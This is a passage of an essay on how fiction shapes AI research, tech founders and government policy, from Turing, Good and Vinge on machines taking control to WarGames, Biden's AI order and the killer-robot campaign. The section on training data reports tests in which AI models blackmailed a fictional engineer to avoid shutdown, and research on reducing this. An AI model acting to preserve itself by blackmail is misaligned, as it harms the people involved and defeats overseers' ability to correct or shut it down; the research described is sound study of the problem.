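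Researchers also use *The Terminator* and *Robot & Frank* when they talk to the public, sometimes only to explain how little the films resemble their work. For ethical questions, they mentioned less obvious sources, including Andrei Tarkovsky's films and *Madame Bovary*. When they imagined future societies, they drew mostly on science fiction, such as Banks's Culture, but their examples also included the Bloomsbury group of writers and artists as a model for life without work.

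Dillon thinks people very rarely read about an invention in fiction and then build it. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, although people often credit his fiction. His fiction did inspire the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to spend six months with other scientists trying, unsuccessfully, to design a space elevator, a device for hauling things into orbit.

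If science fiction does influence career choice, this is the most important of its six roles, because it affects who builds AI. It is also the hardest to confirm. Many people read Asimov as teenagers and went into other work, and some of those who chose robotics would presumably have done so without him. Asking researchers about their reading also draws out more about books than about other influences, such as a good physics teacher. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard call their work a pilot study and want other researchers to test the six categories on larger groups.

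Private papers can avoid some of these problems, because people wrote them before anybody asked about influence. Wiscomb (2021), in *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, used the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to argue that literature influenced his life and work. Like Dillon's examples from Christie and Flaubert, this suggests that looking only for robot stories will miss part of what AI researchers take from books.

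None of these examples shows that a story made a researcher more or less worried about losing control of AI. Someone who enters the field because of Asimov can find the danger either absurd or obvious. The history of the argument about this danger is more useful for answering that question.

### Turing, Good and Vinge

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He said they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He also said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

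Turing expected intellectuals to oppose such machines for fear of losing their jobs. He thought they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines said, which is how the human scientists in Chiang's story about the metahumans spend their time. In another broadcast the same year, Turing suggested that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought humanity would still feel greatly humbled.

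Scholars disagree about how serious Turing was when he imagined machines in control. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called this vision "comic-strip stuff", while others think Turing was mocking people who took their own superiority for granted.

Turing's reasons for expecting machines to overtake people did not come from Butler. But he gave no separate reason for expecting them to take control, and instead referred his listeners to Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Butler had not explained why superior machines would rule either. Later researchers tried to explain this with instrumental convergence, which doesn't rely on any story.

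I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, developed the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

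Good found it curious that so few people made this point outside science fiction, and added that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. He later advised Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, released three years after the paper, so in his case the ideas went from fiction to theory and back. He began the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In 1998 he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

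Good acknowledged science fiction, but his argument doesn't depend on any invented event, so people can test it without having read any fiction. Its weakest step is the assumption that machines keep improving at a substantial rate. If the first machine designs one that is 10% better, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before (5%, then 2.5%, and so on), the machines improve forever but never become more than about 21% better than the first. If every improvement is 10%, the fiftieth successor is more than 100 times better. The outcome depends on how quickly AI research gets harder as machines improve, and fiction provides no evidence about that.

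Vernor Vinge wrote novels and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA, he predicted that within 30 years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He used *singularity* to mean a point beyond which existing ways of predicting the future stop working. He quoted Good's argument and cited the rapid improvement of computer hardware to support his dates.

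Vinge's argument is harder to separate from fiction, because he reached part of it by failing to write a story. In the 1960s he proposed a story about a man with superhuman intelligence to the editor John W. Campbell. As Vinge recalled it, Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Vinge came to see this as a real difficulty, since an author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do. His 1993 essay mentions other science fiction writers who, for the same reason, could no longer imagine the distant future.

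The writers' difficulty is reasonable evidence that people couldn't predict a superintelligence's plans, but not that anyone will build one. For the second claim, Vinge relied on Good's argument and on progress in hardware. Readers can easily confuse the two claims in an essay by a novelist, so those who doubt the second may also dismiss the first.

Fiction may have affected who took up the argument more than it affected the argument itself. Dillon notes that Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) influenced people working on virtual reality. In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), an early essay on superintelligence, Yudkowsky quotes Vinge commenting on one of his own stories. Without Vinge, Yudkowsky could still have found the argument in Good's paper, but a teenager is much more likely to pick up a collection of science fiction than a technical chapter by a statistician. So the argument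 would almost certainly exist without the fiction, but perhaps fewer people would be working on it, or they would have started later.

### Founders and their favourite stories

In 2015 Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX named two floating landing platforms, *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*, after starships in Banks's Culture novels. SpaceX would have used such platforms anyway, so the novels influenced only their names. In 2018 Musk described himself as a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks wrote about. The Culture has neither money nor private companies, so his admiration doesn't extend to everything in the books.

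The case that Banks influenced Neuralink, Musk's brain implant company, is stronger. Many of Banks's characters have a neural lace, a mesh that grows into the brain and connects it to computers. At a conference in June 2016, Musk said people might become like house cats beside a superintelligent AI, and he proposed a neural lace as perhaps the best solution. He helped found Neuralink the same year. Doctors had already implanted electrodes that let paralysed people control a computer, so such implants would exist without Banks, but a company that presented them as a way to keep up with superintelligence might not.

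If Musk took the plan from the novels, he left out that neural laces don't bring the Culture's citizens close to the level of the Minds, which are still so far ahead that Banks compared the humans aboard a ship to pets.

Musk's fear of AI has a clearer source in non-fiction. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He helped found OpenAI in December 2015. Musk went on to repeat the book's argument, though the timing doesn't prove that Bostrom persuaded him. Banks's Culture novels portray superintelligent machines as benevolent, which would have given a reader who knew AI only from them little reason to fear it.

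Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called himself a huge fan of the Culture series in 2018, when Amazon announced a television adaptation of the first novel, *Consider Phlebas*. Amazon had dropped the project by 2020. Bezos's enthusiasm evidently affected the company's television plans, but there is no sign that it affected how Amazon develops AI.

The influence of *Her* on OpenAI is better documented. In September 2023 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, praised the film for predicting how people would use AI. According to Scarlett Johansson, who voices the film's AI, he asked her that month to provide a voice for ChatGPT, and she declined. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT that could laugh and flirt in a woman's voice called Sky, and Altman posted the single word "her". Johansson complained that the voice sounded eerily like her own, and OpenAI withdrew it.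 The company said that Sky was the natural voice of a different actress, whom it had cast before contacting Johansson.

*Her* probably influenced the personality of OpenAI's talking assistant, and it clearly influenced the advertising, which fits Singler's remark that companies design chatbots with existing stories in mind. OpenAI would surely have built a talking assistant without the film, since Apple's Siri was already answering questions aloud in 2011, two years before the film came out. Altman's one-word post recalled the film's charming companion without drawing attention to the ending, in which customers lose that companion without warning.

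### Fiction in the training data

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has claimed that fiction influenced AI models' behavior. In tests in 2025, Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Euronews (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement on X that the "original source" of this behavior was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical post behind the claim, is more cautious. The researchers mainly blame gaps in Claude's safety training, which consisted largely of conversations and didn't prepare it for tasks in which it acts on its own. They think that in such tasks Claude fell back on expectations from *pretraining*, the first stage of training, when it learns from an enormous collection of text. They think these expectations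 "most likely" came from science fiction. As support, they found that Claude behaved worse when the AI in the test had another name. Further training on documents about Anthropic's principles and fictional stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

Good stories could improve a model even if bad ones hadn't caused the problem, so these results don't establish the cause. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by removing the suspect text and training small models from the beginning. Removing most discussion of AI reduced how often a model chose the worse of two actions from 45% to 31%. But the filter removed news and safety research as well as novels, so the experiment can't show how much of the change was due to fiction. Adding documents about AIs behaving well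 in dangerous situations instead reduced the rate to 9%, though these documents closely resembled the test questions. Adding stories about good AIs worked much less well, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's results. Silicon Canals (2026), a technology news site, had called science fiction the proven cause, but corrected this in October. Without any fiction, the training data would still have included researchers' warnings about AIs that resist shutdown, and instrumental convergence suggests that a model with a goal might resist anyway, because it couldn't achieve the goal if it were shut down.

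### WarGames and the directive of 1984

The best-documented case of a film influencing a government is *WarGames*, in which a schoolboy breaks into a military computer. According to Kaplan's history of cyber warfare, *Dark Territory*, President Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday he met officials and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear missiles and arms talks. He put down his notes, retold the plot in detail, and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether something like this could really happen.

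Vessey came back a week later and said, "the problem is much worse than you think." Reagan's question led to memos, working groups and studies. On 17 September 1984, 15 months later, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a confidential directive on the security of government computers. It warned that foreign intelligence agencies were already breaking into such systems on a large scale, and that terrorists and criminals could do the same.

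Kaplan's account is much stronger evidence than a politician's remark about a favourite film. The president asked a specific question because of a film he had seen, a named official investigated it, and a new policy followed. Nobody else at the meeting had seen the film or raised the subject, and some of the legislators were trying not to smile.

But specialists had known about the problem for years. In April 1967 the engineer Willis Ware warned in a paper that anyone who got into one part of a computer network could get into the rest. He was thinking of the ARPANET, the military research network from which the internet later grew. The network's chief scientist asked his superior not to burden the project with security requirements, since getting it to work was hard enough. Vessey could answer Reagan so quickly because he took the question to an assistant secretary of defence who had worked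 at the National Security Agency and knew how spies broke into communications.

Ware also helped with the film. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, weren't sure a boy could reach a military computer by telephone, so they went to see him in 1980. He told them the computer was supposed to be closed to outside lines, but some officers left a way in so that they could work from home at weekends. Reagan was therefore reacting to a warning that an expert had given 16 years earlier, and that reached him through the film.

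Without the film, the government would probably still have acted, but later. In the summer of 1983 the FBI caught a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at a nuclear weapons laboratory and a cancer hospital, and members of Congress held hearings. That might have been enough to prompt a directive within a year or two. But Ware's paper had produced no presidential policy in 16 years, and officials can ignore a warning for much longer if nobody important asks about it.

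The film's effect on policy also faded. The directive put the National Security Agency in charge of protecting all the country's computer networks, and members of Congress objected that a spy agency shouldn't have such power at home. The subject then disappeared from high-level politics for about 12 years. When real intrusions brought it back under President Clinton, senior officials had either forgotten the directive or never heard of it, and the danger seemed new to them.

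Reagan asked about the boy, not the machine. The directive dealt with keeping intruders out of computers, not with whether a computer should ever control nuclear missiles, which the film's characters argue about. The episode shows that a film can draw a president's attention to a neglected danger if the danger already exists and somebody can check it within a week. Nobody could have answered a question about superintelligence as quickly or as definitely.

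### Mission: Impossible and the order of 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the leading developers to share safety test results with the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend with Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about".

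Reed was joking, and his remark was conditional. The rest of the article shows that Biden was already worried about AI before he saw the film. His science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings, and his cabinet had discussed it at two others. In June, before the film came out, he told campaigners in San Francisco to take as long as they needed to explain the subject. The White House had also obtained safety commitments from the companies, and the order built on them. Boak and O'Brien mention the film only to illustrate how AI seemed to come up wherever Biden went, even when he was relaxing.

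Fortune (2023) wrote two days later that the film's AI villain had "helped inspire" the order. The article cites Reed's remark as support, but Reed claimed much less. The stronger claim makes a better story, and readers who come across it later have no reason to suspect that his remark was weaker.

The order's contents suggest other influences as well. Biden gave priority to labelling AI-generated material, which Boak and O'Brien connect with fake pictures he had seen of himself and his dog, and with software he had heard that can imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. He also worried that criminals would use such software to cheat old people by telephone. The film's AI fakes voices and images too, so the film may have made these dangers more vivid. But officials were already working on them, and without the film Biden would almost certainly have signed much the same order at about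 the same time.

Biden's case differs from Reagan's mainly in what had happened before he watched the film. In 1983 the White House had no policy on the subject, and Reagan's question led to one. By the summer of 2023 ChatGPT had been in the news for months, and Biden had told his staff that they couldn't move at the government's normal pace.

### The campaign against killer robots

Reynolds (2023), writing about AI and the military, points to research that finds that science fiction directly influences politics. Some of this research covers how policymakers thought about security during the Cold War, and some covers the groups that want to ban autonomous weapons. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners from these groups and attended their main events, because scholars often asserted a connection between popular culture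 and global policy but seldom observed it.

Carpenter's *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014) reports that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and philosophers worried about killer robots, asked established disarmament groups for help. The groups refused because of the hype around such weapons. They feared that people would treat the subject as science fiction or accuse them of spreading Hollywood-style fears. They launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, six years after scientists had first raised the alarm.

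The campaigners chose their name partly because journalists were already using it. Newspapers had been illustrating articles on military robots with the Terminator since at least 2007, so the campaigners had little hope of avoiding the comparison. Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, thought it better to mention science fiction at once and then move on to the real weapons. Apart from the name, they mostly avoided the films. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham, and with governments they spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" and the laws of war.

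Carpenter watched the first United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, in Geneva in May 2014. No campaigner mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator*. Only supporters of the weapons brought up such films, and they did so to suggest that the campaign was hype. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of demonising the weapons. This is close to what Kitzinger calls an alibi.

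Campaigners have an interest in telling an interviewer that they don't exploit people's fears, so I treat their account of their motives with some caution. Carpenter's observations in Geneva are a useful check on that account, though people may choose their words more carefully in front of diplomats than in a fundraising letter. Her survey experiment with Young, in which the name made no significant difference, also supports it. Carpenter concludes that the groups are voicing a concern that people already have. But the name does seem to attract journalists, and a campaign needs press coverage even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion of the weapons.

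A campaign of this kind would probably have arisen without the films. Many of the same groups had already helped to win treaties against landmines and cluster bombs without the help of famous films, and their main objections to autonomous weapons were similar. A robot, like a mine, may be unable to tell a soldier from a civilian, and it is hard to hold anyone responsible when it kills the wrong person.

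Fiction seems to have both helped and hindered the campaign. It brought the campaigners attention once they had started, but it also gave their opponents an easy way to dismiss them. It had also helped delay the campaign's start, because serious organisations didn't want to be associated with the Terminator. Without the films, the campaign might well have begun a few years earlier, under a less dramatic name.
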